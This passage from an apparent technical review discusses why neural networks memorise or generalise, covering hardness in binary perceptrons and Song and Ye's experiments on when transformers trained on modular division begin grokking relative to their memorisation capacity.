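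The role of the rare clusters is also unsettled. In the symmetric version, large connected clusters exist at every load below capacity, including loads far above those known algorithms can solve. Their existence therefore can't be what makes a problem easy, and Gamarnik and colleagues wrote that the cause of the gap "remains a mystery". Another proposal is that algorithms fail at the load where the densest clusters stop being part of one huge connected structure. Physicists' calculations put this load at 0.77 to 0.78 for the standard version, very close to where practical algorithms stop working, and at about 1.58 for the symmetric version with κ = 1. The bounds from overlap gaps have been moving towards 1.58, so overlap gaps and the loss of connectivity may be closely related explanations. Gong and Li list it as an open question whether algorithms fail exactly where the connected structures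 disappear.

The size of the gap also depends on the margin. Jo and Lee found that for large positive κ, their threshold and the capacity agree to leading order. For large negative κ, which lets the totals fall below zero, the capacity exceeds their threshold by a factor of order κ².

The discrete weights matter even more, because the problem is convex when weights can take any value. N such weights can store about 2N random labels at zero margin. Any average of two solutions also satisfies every constraint, and an efficient algorithm can find a solution whenever one exists, as Huang and colleagues note. With weights of ±1, the average of two different solutions contains zeros, which are not allowed. Ordinary networks have continuous weights, but their hidden layers make the problem non-convex, so the perceptron results do not show whether such networks have a similar gap.

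### Hardness and preference

A binary perceptron with random labels has no generalising solution for an algorithm to find instead of a memorising one. An algorithm that fails at a load of 0.8 returns no solution. This failure is an example of *hardness*, because memorising solutions are representable but the algorithm cannot reach them.

A network trained on real labels can also miss a memorising solution because of *preference*, meaning that training could have reached it but found a generalising solution instead. Inception's good test accuracy when trained on true labels suggests preference, because it could also fit random labels. Small transformers can be slow to fit random labels, so both preference and the difficulty of finding a memorising solution within a limited training budget may contribute.

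Even at low loads, where perceptron algorithms succeed, they find solutions in rare clusters and miss nearly all the others. The theorems about isolated solutions suggest that this happens because such solutions are hard to find, rather than because of a bias towards clusters, since the algorithms covered by the theorems cannot reliably find an isolated solution.

Hardness can also stop an algorithm from finding the solution that generalises. In the teacher–student version of the perceptron, the general rule is a hidden setting of the weights that produces the labels, and with enough examples it becomes the only solution. Benedetti and colleagues studied this version with an output that switches between plus and minus as the weighted sum of the inputs grows. The more rapidly the output switches, the more examples message passing needs to recover the hidden weights, and this number can grow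 without limit.

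## Modular division: the size at which a network could memorise and the size at which it does

A network with about 55,200 parameters (P_mem) has room to store the answers for division modulo the prime 113. Song and Ye found that networks of this size generalise without memorising first. Networks needed about 2.5 times as many parameters for every run to fit its training set before generalising. This factor appears to be higher for larger primes, but the estimates are much less certain.

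### The task and the networks

Dividing a by b modulo a prime p means finding the number from 0 to p − 1 that gives a when multiplied by b modulo p. Modulo 7, for example, 4/6 is 3, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Each pair of a and nonzero b has exactly one answer, so the full table has p(p − 1) entries.

Song and Ye used all ten primes from 97 to 139. They trained on a random half of each prime's division table and tested on the other half. The network receives a problem as four symbols, such as "4", "/", "6" and "=", and has to give the fifth. The symbols don't indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the network has to learn how the numbers are related from the training problems. The task and most of the training settings match those of Power and colleagues.

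All the networks in the main experiment are transformers with two blocks and one attention head, the part that passes information between symbols. Only the width d varies. The number of parameters is

P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d.

Each block has 4d² weights for attention and 12d² for the layers that process each symbol separately, which makes 32d² for the two blocks. The second term comes from the input and output layers, which each have d weights for every one of the p + 2 symbols, and from five normalisation layers with d weights each. At p = 113, a width of 20 gives 17,500 parameters.

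Song and Ye trained each network size with ten random seeds. They used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, each update also shrank the weights by 0.1%. They used a dropout rate of 0.2 and batches of 512 examples, and trained for at most 5,000 epochs.

### Measuring the delay

For each run, let E_train be the first epoch at which training accuracy exceeds 99%, and E_val the first at which test accuracy exceeds 98%. The generalisation delay is

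ΔE = max(0, E_val − E_train).

A run that passes the training threshold at epoch 300 and the test threshold at epoch 420 has a delay of 120 epochs. If it passes the test threshold at epoch 290 instead, the delay is zero. Song and Ye set the test threshold slightly lower because some runs passed 98% on the test set early but took many epochs to gain the last percentage point.

The delay for a given size is the smallest delay among its ten seeds. The onset is the smallest measured network for which this minimum is above zero, so every run at that size fits the training set before it generalises. If unfinished runs make it unclear whether every smaller measured network has at least one run with no delay, the onset is unresolved. Song and Ye could identify the onset for all ten primes in the main experiment.

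Several of these choices move the onset towards larger networks. A single run without a delay rules out a size, even if the other nine have one. The lower test threshold shortens the delays. Judging by Song and Ye's medians, the onset would typically come at networks about a quarter smaller if both thresholds were 99%. They also recorded training accuracy with dropout active, which makes a network appear to fit its training set later than it does. An onset based on the typical run might be more informative, but when they tried the median and the mean delay, unfinished runs at small widths left all ten onsets unresolved.

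### Three regimes

As the networks grow, their behaviour changes in three stages:

- **Underfitting.** Networks far below P_mem can neither store the answers nor learn to divide, and both accuracies stay low.
- **Immediate generalisation.** Training and test accuracy rise together, and in at least one run the network passes the test threshold no later than the training threshold. This regime begins below P_mem and continues well above it.
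- **Grokking.** From the onset, every run fits its training set first and generalises later.

"Immediate" means only that the two accuracies reach their thresholds without a delay between them. A small network may need thousands of epochs to reach either threshold.

The onsets are less clear-cut than the list suggests, because some runs at larger widths have no delay. At p = 149, every run at width 112 had a delay, but at least one run at width 124 had none. In a separate set of five runs at width 1,000, the mean delay was 36 epochs and the minimum was again zero. These results do not change the onset, because the definition does not require a delay at every larger width. Adding that requirement changes the typical onset for the ten main primes by only about 2%.

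### Solving the task without room for the answers

Networks with fewer than P_mem parameters should be unable to store all their training answers, yet many of them solve the task. In a separate set of 400 runs at p = 113, Song and Ye varied the width from 20 to 256 and the weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0. All 300 runs with widths of 40 or more reached 99% test accuracy. So did 88 of the 100 runs with widths from 20 to 32, where the networks have about a third to three quarters of P_mem parameters. Only 12 runs failed, so at least 13 of the 25 runs at width 20 succeeded.

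The straight line fitted to the random-label experiments gives a network of width 20 a capacity of about 14,400 bits, a third of what the 6,328 training answers would require. This width is within the range that Song and Ye measured, so the figure is not an extrapolation. Most of the 100 runs used weaker weight decay than the capacity experiments, so their networks may have been able to store more. Still, a network that can store only a third of the answers can hardly get 99% of them right by memorising, so it must be using some regularity in the table.

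The regularity is simple. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To divide 4 by 6, we subtract their exponents, 4 − 3 = 1, and look up 3¹ = 3. If the difference is negative, we add 6. The same method works for every prime with a suitable base, so division modulo p is subtraction modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed, as Power and colleagues pointed out. Zero is the only exception, and zero divided by any other number is zero. A network that uses this rule only needs to store each number's exponent and subtract.

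Song and Ye found traces of such a rule in trained networks. They ordered the nonzero numbers by their exponents and broke the output weights down into waves of different frequencies along that order. In ten networks of width 128, between four and nine frequencies dominated. Removing these frequencies reduced median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only them and the constant part preserved 94.0%. Removing the same number of other frequencies made almost no difference.

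Each frequency takes two numbers per symbol, a sine and a cosine, so a width of 18 would be enough to represent nine frequencies. Song and Ye did not calculate the smallest network that can carry out the whole rule.

### The gap at p = 113

At p = 113, all ten runs had a delay at width 62, where the network has 137,578 parameters, about 2.5 times P_mem. Networks with between P_mem and 137,578 parameters have enough estimated capacity to memorise the training set, but at least some of their runs generalise without memorising it first.

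Not all of this gap can count as a preference for the general rule, because it is also hard to train a network of this size to memorise. Song and Ye trained some networks for up to 30,000 epochs on 6,328 random labels, the same number as in the division training set. The results, with the sizes as multiples of P_mem, fit together like this:

| Width | Parameters | Multiple of P_mem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
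| 20–32 | 17,500–40,300 | 0.3–0.7 | 88 of 100 runs on division generalise |
| 38 | 55,100 | 1.0 | Estimated capacity equals the bits in the training labels |
| 52 | 98,700 | 1.8 | Neither of two runs fits the random labels in 30,000 epochs |
| 56 | 113,500 | 2.1 | Both of two runs fit the random labels, after 10,416 and 11,724 epochs |
| 62 | 137,600 | 2.5 | All ten runs on division fit the training set before generalising |

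A memorising solution may exist at width 52, but training does not seem to reach one even with six times the usual budget. Up to about twice P_mem, networks may therefore generalise immediately because memorising is not a practical alternative. At this prime, the gap is better evidence of selection only in the narrow range from roughly 2 to 2.5 times P_mem. However, random labels are only a stand-in for the division table, and two runs per width are too few to locate the boundary precisely.

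The ratio also depends on the capacity constant. In an earlier version of the paper, Song and Ye measured capacity without dropout and found 2.16 bits per parameter instead of 0.785. With the higher constant, P_mem would be about 20,100 parameters, and the onset would be at nearly seven times P_mem. The 0.785 figure is fairer to use here because the networks trained on division also used dropout.

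### Larger primes

Across the ten main primes, the onset grows roughly as p^3.15, while P_mem grows roughly as p^2.21. The ratio of the onset to P_mem therefore increases with p, from about 2.2 at p = 97 to 3.1 at p = 139, as calculated from the fitted power law.

Song and Ye also studied eleven primes from 149 to 197, with ten widths per prime and five seeds per width. The table compares their onsets with P_mem. The last column is calculated from their figures and the constant of 0.785 bits per parameter.

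| Prime | P_mem | Onset (parameters) | Onset / P_mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 102,000 | 740,000 | 7 |
| 151 | 105,000 | 790,000 | 8 |
| 157 | 114,000 | 560,000 | 5 |
| 163 | 124,000 | 790,000 | 6 |
| 167 | 131,000 | 2.5 million | 19 |
| 173 | 141,000 | 1.8 million | 13 |
| 179 | 152,000 | 6.0 million | 40 |
| 181 | 156,000 | 3.4 million | 22 |
| 191 | 176,000 | 4.3 million | 24 |
| 193 | 180,000 | unresolved | – |
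| 197 | 188,000 | 3.3 million | 18 |

At 20 times P_mem, the training labels would take up only a twentieth of the estimated capacity. Networks with that much spare capacity fit random labels easily, so an inability to find memorising solutions can't explain why some runs still generalise immediately. These primes are therefore better evidence than p = 113 that training can select the general rule when it could also find a memorising solution.

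The individual ratios are rough, however. With ten widths per prime, the onset could lie anywhere between the recorded size and the next smaller one, and with only five seeds, a size can more easily qualify by chance. At p = 149, Song and Ye also ran ten seeds on a different set of widths. All ten had a delay at width 112 (about 436,000 parameters), which is 4.3 times P_mem, compared with 7 in the table. The onset could be even smaller, because unfinished runs left one smaller size unresolved. At width 96, or 3.2 times P_mem, six of the ten runs had a delay. Extending the power law from the smaller primes gives a ratio of about 3.3, so 7 is probably too high.

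At p = 197, by contrast, the recorded onset at width 316 no longer counts when ten seeds are run, because eight runs had delays of one or two epochs and two had none. Song and Ye also found no onset at eighteen other widths, which gave networks of between 110,000 and 10 million parameters. For the primes 173, 181 and 191, they did find sizes at which all ten seeds had a delay, so grokking does not simply stop after 167. But when delays last only an epoch or two, a single seed can decide whether a size counts as an onset, so a ratio of 18 or 24 is not a precise measurement.

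### Less training data

The gap nearly closes when the training set is smaller. Song and Ye repeated the experiment at p = 197 with smaller shares of the table, using five seeds per width. P_mem falls with the number of training answers, but the onset falls much faster:

| Share of the table used for training | P_mem | Onset (parameters) | Onset / P_mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150,000 | 760,000 | 5.0 |
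| 30% | 113,000 | 210,000 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 94,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 |

The ratios are again calculations, based on eight to ten widths per row, but the spacing of the widths alone cannot explain a drop from 5.0 to 1.1. So networks do not start to memorise first at a fixed multiple of P_mem.

With less data, a network has fewer answers to store but also fewer examples from which to learn the rule. Power and colleagues found that having fewer examples can greatly slow generalisation. They tested this on a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together.

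Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also found that data mattered more than width. Across 384 configurations of a plain network with two hidden layers, doubling the training data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it 1.2 times as fast. The fitted formula explains 73% of the variation.

### What it means to memorise first

In these experiments, a network that "follows the memorising path" fits its training set first and generalises later. At p = 113, every run with a width of 40 or more eventually generalised, including those far beyond the onset. Network size affects which solution training selects first but not the final one, at least with half the table and the range of weight decay that Song and Ye tested.

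The delay between memorising and generalising can be short, lasting only a few epochs near the onset. Song and Ye followed one network of width 128, ten times P_mem, and checked it every five epochs with dropout switched off. It had passed 99% training accuracy by epoch 55 (about 700 updates) and 99% test accuracy by epoch 95 (about 1,200 updates). Power and colleagues recorded a far longer delay in a transformer that also had two layers and a width of 128, but they left out weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

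A positive delay means only that test accuracy was still below 98% when training accuracy passed 99%, so it does not prove that the network ever held a pure memorising solution. If the delay is one epoch, test accuracy may already have been 95% at that point, which no lookup table could achieve.

Even in the run with width 128, features of the general rule were growing before epoch 55, while the network was still fitting its training set. The frequencies that would dominate the finished network had reached 1.5 times an average share by epoch 25 and twice an average share by epoch 40. This is a single run, but it suggests that the memorising and general solutions develop side by side, and that the delay reflects which of them first becomes good enough to fit the training examples.

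### An earlier map of size and data

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already varied both network size and the amount of data. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 problems. They used widths from 4 to 100, training sets of 2,000 to 5,000 problems, and 11 seeds for each combination.

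Their map has two boundaries. One is the number of random labels that a network can memorise, which grows with the network's size. To measure it, they gave random labels to all 12,769 problems, with the same label for a + b and b + a, and counted how many the trained network got right. The other is the *critical dataset size*, the smallest training set from which a network eventually generalises. This size shrinks as the network grows. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

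The boundaries separate four kinds of training:

| Regime | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Width 8, 3,000 examples | The network memorises part of the training set, then both accuracies rise as it partly generalises |
| Ungrokking | Width 32, 2,600 examples | It memorises the whole training set and never generalises |
| Semi-grokking | Width 32, 3,000 examples | It memorises the training set and later generalises in part |
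| Grokking | Width 64, 3,000 examples | It memorises the training set and later generalises almost completely |

With 2,600 examples, test accuracy rises with width, drops to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rises again. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy does not drop this way, and networks go directly from progression to grokking as width increases.

Song and Ye's main results do not include ungrokking. In ungrokking, training selects the memorising solution first and also ends with it, because the training set is too small for a network of that size to go on to learn the rule.

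The two studies also seem to disagree about the size at which grokking begins. On the map by Huang and colleagues, a network with enough data starts to grok once it can memorise its whole training set, whereas Song and Ye's networks generalise immediately over a wide range of sizes above P_mem. However, Huang and colleagues drew that boundary from their random-label measurements and did not look for the exact size at which the delay begins. They also trained on 16% to 39% of the table, compared with half for Song and Ye. In Song and Ye's runs at p = 197, grokking began almost at P_mem when the networks trained on a quarter of the table. The amount of data may therefore explain much of the disagreement, although the tasks and architectures differ too.

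## How memorisation time and generalisation time decide which solution is found

Song and Ye attribute the gap between P_mem and the onset of grokking to speed. A network with room for the training answers still needs time to store them. If it learns to divide before it finishes storing them, its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy, without a delay. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up much more than learning to divide. At some size memorising should become faster than learning to divide, and grokking should begin there.

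Two earlier studies measured how fast networks of different sizes fit their training data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) counted the epochs that image networks needed to get every training example right when random noise replaced some of the pictures. Training took longer with smaller networks and larger training sets, and the effect was stronger for noise than for real pictures. Real pictures share patterns, so an additional one may add little to learn, whereas the network has to memorise each additional noise picture separately.

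Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed fewer passes through the training text before they predicted 90% of its words correctly, but the researchers did not settle why. Their measure also counts words that a model could predict from general knowledge of English, so it mixes memorising with learning rules. Song and Ye timed the two processes separately.

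### Measuring the two times

T_mem is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random training set is the same size as the division training set, 6,328 examples for the prime 113. T_gen is the number of epochs a network of the same size takes to reach 99% test accuracy on division. Song and Ye planned ten runs per network size and prime for each measurement, and averaged the times of the runs that reached the threshold.

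The average excludes runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. If half the runs at some size finish after 4,000 epochs and the rest would have needed 10,000, the recorded average is 4,000. The exclusion mostly affects T_mem in small networks, where many runs fail to finish.

T_mem also uses training accuracy recorded with dropout on, whereas T_gen uses test accuracy with dropout off. When Song and Ye scored random-label runs with dropout off, the memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter, with the largest change in narrow networks. So a claim like "memorising takes three times as long as generalising" depends a good deal on how accuracy is scored.

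The random task also differs from division in its inputs. All four of its input symbols are random, whereas every division problem has the same two signs in the same places and differs only in its two numbers. Song and Ye acknowledge that two training sets with equal information content are not necessarily equally hard to fit. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) gives an example from other algorithmic tasks, where a short random target took longer to fit than a larger target generated by a rule. Huang and colleagues kept the inputs the same by putting random labels on the addition problems themselves. Putting random labels on the division problems would likewise be a closer control here.

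### The two fitted laws

The memorisation times for all ten main primes fall roughly on one curve when plotted against the capacity fraction f, the bits to memorise divided by the network's estimated capacity. A large network with a large training set takes about as many epochs as a small network with a small one, provided that f is the same. The curve is close to an exponential:

T_mem = B × exp(γf)

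For generalisation, Song and Ye fitted a power law in the prime p and the number of parameters P:

T_gen = A × p^a × P^(−b)

The memorisation law has two fits, one to every measured size and one only to sizes with f between 0.22 and 2.75. The fit of the generalisation law uses that same range.

| Fit | Result | Finished runs | Unfinished runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_mem, full range | 12.07 × exp(11.11 f) | 3,324 | 1,076 |
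| T_mem, window | B × exp(15.47 f) | 674 | 966 |
| T_gen, window | A × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.109) | 3,058 | 212 |

Constants from different rows of the table cannot be combined. B = 12.07 applies only to the full-range fit. For the window fits, the position of the crossing depends only on the ratio A/B, which is about 2.7 × 10⁸ when calculated from Song and Ye's other figures. The window's upper limit is misleading for T_mem because hardly any random-label run finishes above f = 0.5, so in practice the steeper exponent describes networks with f between about 0.22 and 0.5.

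Runs with two new seeds at p = 113 agree well with the full-range law. At f = 0.036 they took 17 epochs on average, compared with 18 under the law, and at f = 0.378 they took 814, compared with about 800.

The two times cross because one follows an exponential and the other a power law. Doubling a network's parameters halves f. According to the window fits, halving f from 0.44 to 0.22 makes memorising about 30 times as fast but generalising only 2.2 times as fast.

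Larger primes need more weight updates to generalise, even though the exponent on p is negative when time is measured in epochs. An epoch covers the whole training set, which grows with the square of p, so the number of updates rises roughly as p^1.55.

The exponent on P is probably specific to these transformers and this range of sizes. For networks about 64 wide, P^(−1.109) is roughly width^(−2.1), so a network twice as wide would generalise about four times as fast. For the plain networks Kataria trained, the exponent on width was only −0.27. If generalisation time depends so weakly on size, the crossing would have to come almost entirely from faster memorising.

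### The crossing at p = 113

The laws cross at the value of P where the two times are equal. At p = 113, this is about 240,000 parameters, or a width of 83, which is more than four times P_mem and corresponds to a capacity fraction of 0.23. We calculate the following ratios from the window fits.

| Width | Parameters | f | T_mem / T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 113,500 | 0.49 | 23 |
| 62 | 137,600 | 0.40 | 8 |
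| 72 | 182,800 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 83 | 240,000 | 0.23 | 1.0 |

The onset for this prime is at width 62, well before the crossing. According to the fitted laws, memorising random labels at that width takes about eight times as long as learning to divide. Yet every division run at that width fitted its training set first.

The mismatch in size (62 against 83) means a large mismatch in time, because T_mem changes steeply with size. Some of the mismatch arises because T_mem is scored with dropout on, and it would be several times shorter with dropout off. But the training accuracy that defines the onset also includes dropout, so changing the scoring would probably move the onset too.

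A second likely reason is that the first fit near the onset is partly general. The shortest delays at widths 62, 64 and 66 were only two or three epochs, so these networks had probably already learned features of the division rule that helped them fit their training problems. Such features don't help a network fit random labels, so T_mem then overstates how long the first fit takes.

### Slow memorising without a competitor

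Competition cannot explain the whole range between P_mem and the crossing, because small networks also fail to memorise random labels, where there is no rule to learn. In Song and Ye's 30,000-epoch runs on random labels at p = 113, networks of width 56 (f = 0.49) took more than 10,000 epochs to memorise the labels. Networks of width 52 (f = 0.56) and two runs at width 50 (f = 0.60) had still not memorised them by the end.

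The gap can be divided roughly at 110,000 parameters, with slow memorising explaining the part below and competition the part above. If the gap is measured from P_mem to the onset, slow memorising accounts for about 70% of it and competition for about 30%. If it is measured from P_mem to the fitted crossing, these shares are roughly reversed.

The boundary at 110,000 depends on how long the networks are trained. With the usual 5,000 epochs, the runs at width 56 would have counted as failures, and with a million epochs, the runs at width 52 might succeed.

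It is unclear whether the runs at width 52 would ever finish. The full-range exponential law predicts about 2,700 epochs at f = 0.49, a quarter of what the runs needed, so memorisation time grows faster than that law predicts as f approaches one half. This resembles critical slowing down in physics, where the time a process takes grows without limit as a system nears a threshold.

Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, trained networks of different widths w to predict the next chord in Bach's chorales and recorded how long each took to reach a small target loss. Near a critical width w_c, the time grew in proportion to 1/(w − w_c). Narrower networks never reached the target. For a loss of 0.01 bits, the estimated critical width was about 110 with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. Hertz and Tyrcha estimated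 these widths by plotting the inverse of the training time against width and extrapolating the curve to zero.

The same calculation with the random-label times at widths 64 and 56 gives a critical width of about 55, which would explain why widths 52 and 50 failed. Exponential growth would also explain the failures. If the time grows from its value at width 56 with the steeper exponent of 15.47, width 52 would need about 34,000 epochs, just over the limit. Two widths are too few to tell which explanation is right, and Song and Ye do not claim to have located a divergence.

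There is a similar explanation for in-context learning, in which a transformer works out a pattern from examples in its input. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds in the diversity of the training data. Beyond one, the part of the network that generalises forms before the network memorises, because more diverse data slow down memorising but leave the time that part takes to form about the same. Beyond the other, the network lacks the capacity to memorise the data. Generalisation can therefore look like the result of relative speed or of limited capacity, depending on which threshold an experiment crosses. In modular division, both seem to operate, at different sizes of the same network.

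### Does the crossing predict the onset?

Song and Ye tested their hypothesis on the ten main primes by comparing the crossing for each prime with the onset. They located each crossing by joining the averaged measurements with straight lines on logarithmic scales, rather than by using the fitted laws.

The two give almost the same ordering of the primes, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Both grow with the prime, so a high correlation is unsurprising. P_mem also grows with the prime, so it would rank the onsets well too.

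In absolute terms, the crossing typically overestimates the network size at onset, which is about 32% smaller. A statistical test clearly rejects that the two coincide. With both accuracy thresholds at 99%, the typical onset falls to about half the size of the crossing.

As a harder test, Song and Ye checked whether the crossing adds anything to simpler predictors. They fitted the ten onsets with P_mem alone and then with P_mem and the crossing together. Adding the crossing improved the fit far more than chance would explain (p = 0.000004). It also improved a fit that used the prime, but adding the prime to a fit that already used the crossing brought no detectable improvement.

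This is the best statistical evidence for the hypothesis, but it has a weakness. The onset and T_gen come from the same division runs, and both depend on test accuracy, one at 98% and the other at 99%. If the runs for one prime happen to generalise slowly, T_gen is longer, which moves the crossing to a smaller network. The delays are also longer, which moves the onset in the same direction. The crossing and the onset would therefore shift together even if the random-label measurements contributed nothing.

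P_mem follows a smooth formula and can't reflect accidents of this kind, so some of the crossing's advantage over it may come from measuring T_gen and the delay on the same runs. Measuring them on separate runs would settle this. All the fits also use the same ten onsets, and no primes were held back to check the predictions.

The eleven larger primes give a further comparison, with five runs at each size. The onsets, as multiples of the crossing, are calculated from Song and Ye's figures. The last column counts the sizes at which the hypothesis holds, meaning that every run has a delay if T_mem is shorter than T_gen, and at least one run has no delay if T_mem is longer.

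| Prime | Measured crossing (parameters) | Onset as a multiple of the crossing | Sizes where the hypothesis works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 620,000 | 1.2 | 9 of 9 |
| 151 | 870,000 | 0.9 | 7 of 9 |
| 157 | 760,000 | 0.7 | 8 of 9 |
| 163 | 980,000 | 0.8 | 8 of 9 |
| 167 | 1.7 million | 1.4 | 6 of 10 |
| 173 | 1.7 million | 1.0 | 5 of 10 |
| 179 | 7.4 million | 0.8 | 6 of 10 |
| 181 | 2.5 million | 1.3 | 5 of 10 |
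| 191 | 10 million | 0.4 | 8 of 10 |
| 193 | 7.6 million | – | 7 of 10 |
| 197 | 12 million | 0.3 | 8 of 10 |

The hypothesis holds at 32 of the 36 sizes up to 163. For the larger primes it holds at 45 of 70, and at 173 and 181 it holds only half the time. The onset also no longer comes consistently before the crossing, so a fixed correction of 32% would not work for these primes.

### Other training settings

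Song and Ye also repeated the comparison with other training settings and tasks. In many cases they could not locate both the crossing and the onset, often because unfinished runs in small networks left the onset unresolved. This happens even at the standard settings when only four or five seeds are used. With four seeds, they located both sizes for only one of five primes.

| What varies | Cases with both sizes known | Rank correlation | Typical onset relative to the crossing |
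|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0 to 3 | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | 63% smaller |
| Share of the table used for training, 30% to 70% | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | 43% smaller |
| Learning rate, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | 26% smaller |
| Scale of the starting weights, 0.5 to 2 | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | 27% smaller |
| Depth, 2 to 10 blocks | 2 of 25 | – | – |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 59% smaller |
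| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 60% smaller |

Addition and multiplication give the clearest support, since the crossing predicts the right or nearly right order of the primes in both. But it overestimates the onset by a factor of about two and a half.

The weight-decay results are mixed. At a decay of 0.3, the onset and crossing sizes are both known for all six primes, and they rank the primes in the same order. At 0.01, however, the typical onset is less than a quarter of the crossing. Across all the decay settings, adding the crossing does not detectably improve a prediction that already uses the prime and the decay strength. For deeper networks, two cases out of 25 are too few to support a conclusion.

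### Slowing down one of the processes

Changing a network's size changes both its memorisation time and its generalisation time, so an experiment that changes only one of them tests the hypothesis more directly. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) came close to such an experiment in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, using networks that generate small black-and-white images.

Each training image has 36 pixels divided into groups, and every group obeys a parity rule, such as having an even number of black pixels. The researchers recorded when the generated images began to obey the rule and when they began to copy training images. Memorisation time grew almost in proportion to the number of training images and hardly depended on the rule. The time to learn the rule depended strongly on group size but only mildly on the number of images, so adding images delays memorisation much more than it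 delays learning the rule.

With groups of six pixels, the networks did not learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 images, because they memorised the images first. They did learn it from sets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 images. This fits the idea that the order of the two processes decides the outcome. Unlike in grokking, the networks that memorised did not go on to learn the rule.

Wang and colleagues found no exponential, but their result is compatible with one. When f is very small, exp(γf) is close to 1, so the number of epochs hardly changes as the training set grows. The number of updates then grows in proportion to the number of examples, which is roughly what they observed.

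### The critical prime

Under the fitted laws, memorisation time and generalisation time no longer cross beyond a certain prime, so networks of every size should generalise without a delay. Song and Ye could check this with larger primes.

To see why, let x = γf. Because f = K/(CP), where K is the number of bits to memorise and C the capacity per parameter, the number of parameters is P = γK/(Cx). Setting the two laws equal and taking logarithms gives

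x − b ln x = R(p), where R(p) = ln(A p^a / B) − b ln(γK/C).

The left side depends on the prime only through x. Its minimum, at x = b, is b(1 − ln b), or 0.994 for b = 1.109. The right side falls as the prime grows. It is about 2.14 at p = 113 and 1.54 at p = 139, and it reaches 0.994 at p = 167.9. For any larger prime, no value of x satisfies the equation. When Song and Ye repeated the fit on random resamples of the ten primes, 95% of the estimates of this cutoff lay between 149 and 193.

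Below the critical prime, the equation has two solutions. At p = 113, the second is at about 5 million parameters, where generalising would become faster than memorising again. This happens because the exponential law for memorising levels off at B epochs, while the power law for generalising keeps falling towards zero. As p grows, the two solutions move closer together, until they merge at p = 167.9 and about 1.8 million parameters.

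This calculation extrapolates the laws far outside the range where they were fitted. The crossings merge at f = 0.07, but the window begins at 0.22, which at p = 113 corresponds to a width of 85. The power law also appears to fail in larger networks. In four single runs at widths from 64 to 512, generalisation time fell only as width^(−0.12), compared with width^(−2.1) in the fitted law. The widest networks even took longer to learn division at the fixed learning rate. If T_gen stops falling, the arguments for a second crossing and a critical prime both fail.

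The measurements agree with the prediction only as a trend. Song and Ye trained each network size with ten seeds. Sizes at which all ten runs had a delay became rarer as the prime grew, but did not vanish at 168. They found three such sizes at 173, one at 181, one at 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. At 199, 30 of the 190 runs across 19 widths had a delay, but no width had a delay in all ten runs. In the direct measurements, T_mem and T_gen also cross at every prime from 173 to 197, where the fitted laws have no crossing, although the crossing at 197 appeared in only 84% of resamples.

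The results are still evidence against the earlier pattern simply continuing. A power law fitted to the ten main onsets predicts an onset at about 810,000 parameters for p = 197, with an interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. The grid covered that range, but no onset appeared.

Part of the disappearance may come from measuring the delay in epochs. An epoch has 13 updates at p = 113 and 38 at p = 197, so a delay of 30 updates would span two or three epochs at the smaller prime but less than one at the larger, where it could easily register as zero. Requiring every run to have a delay makes this worse. At p = 151 and width 744, for instance, the average delay over five runs was 4.6 epochs, but at least one run had none.

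### Why memorising might slow exponentially

Song and Ye suggest that interference between examples could explain the exponential. Examples share weights, so a change that helps the network fit a new example can make its answers to others wrong. To keep those answers right, training has to cancel part of the change. The more examples the network already stores per parameter, the less of each change remains.

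The model treats an attempted update as an arrow in a space with P dimensions, one for each parameter. Each stored example rules out movement in c of these dimensions, chosen at random. Removing those components leaves, on average, a share 1 − c/P of the arrow's squared length. After n examples, the remaining share is

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ exp(−nc/P).

If progress is proportional to this share, the time to finish is proportional to exp(nc/P). The n labels take n log₂ V bits, where V is the number of possible labels, so this has the same form as the fitted law, with γ = cC / log₂ V.

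Song and Ye set c to V − 1. To keep classifying an example correctly, the network has to keep the correct label's score above each of the V − 1 others. At p = 113, V is 115, so each of the 6,328 examples rules out 114 directions. The surviving share of an update is then about 27% in a network of width 128, 5% at the fitted crossing and 0.2% at width 56. The predicted γ is 114 × 0.785 / 6.85, or about 13.1, which lies between the fitted values of 11.1 and 15.5.

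Only the formula for the average remaining share is proved, and the proof assumes that the directions are random and independent. Real examples do not meet this assumption. For instance, raising the scores of all labels equally changes no answer, so the restrictions from different examples share some structure. Predicting training time from the remaining share requires further assumptions: that the last few unfitted examples determine the finishing time, that an epoch of training resembles one round of these cancellations, and that speed is proportional to the remaining share. Song and Ye also chose c after seeing the data, and they have not measured how many directions an example restricts in a trained transformer.

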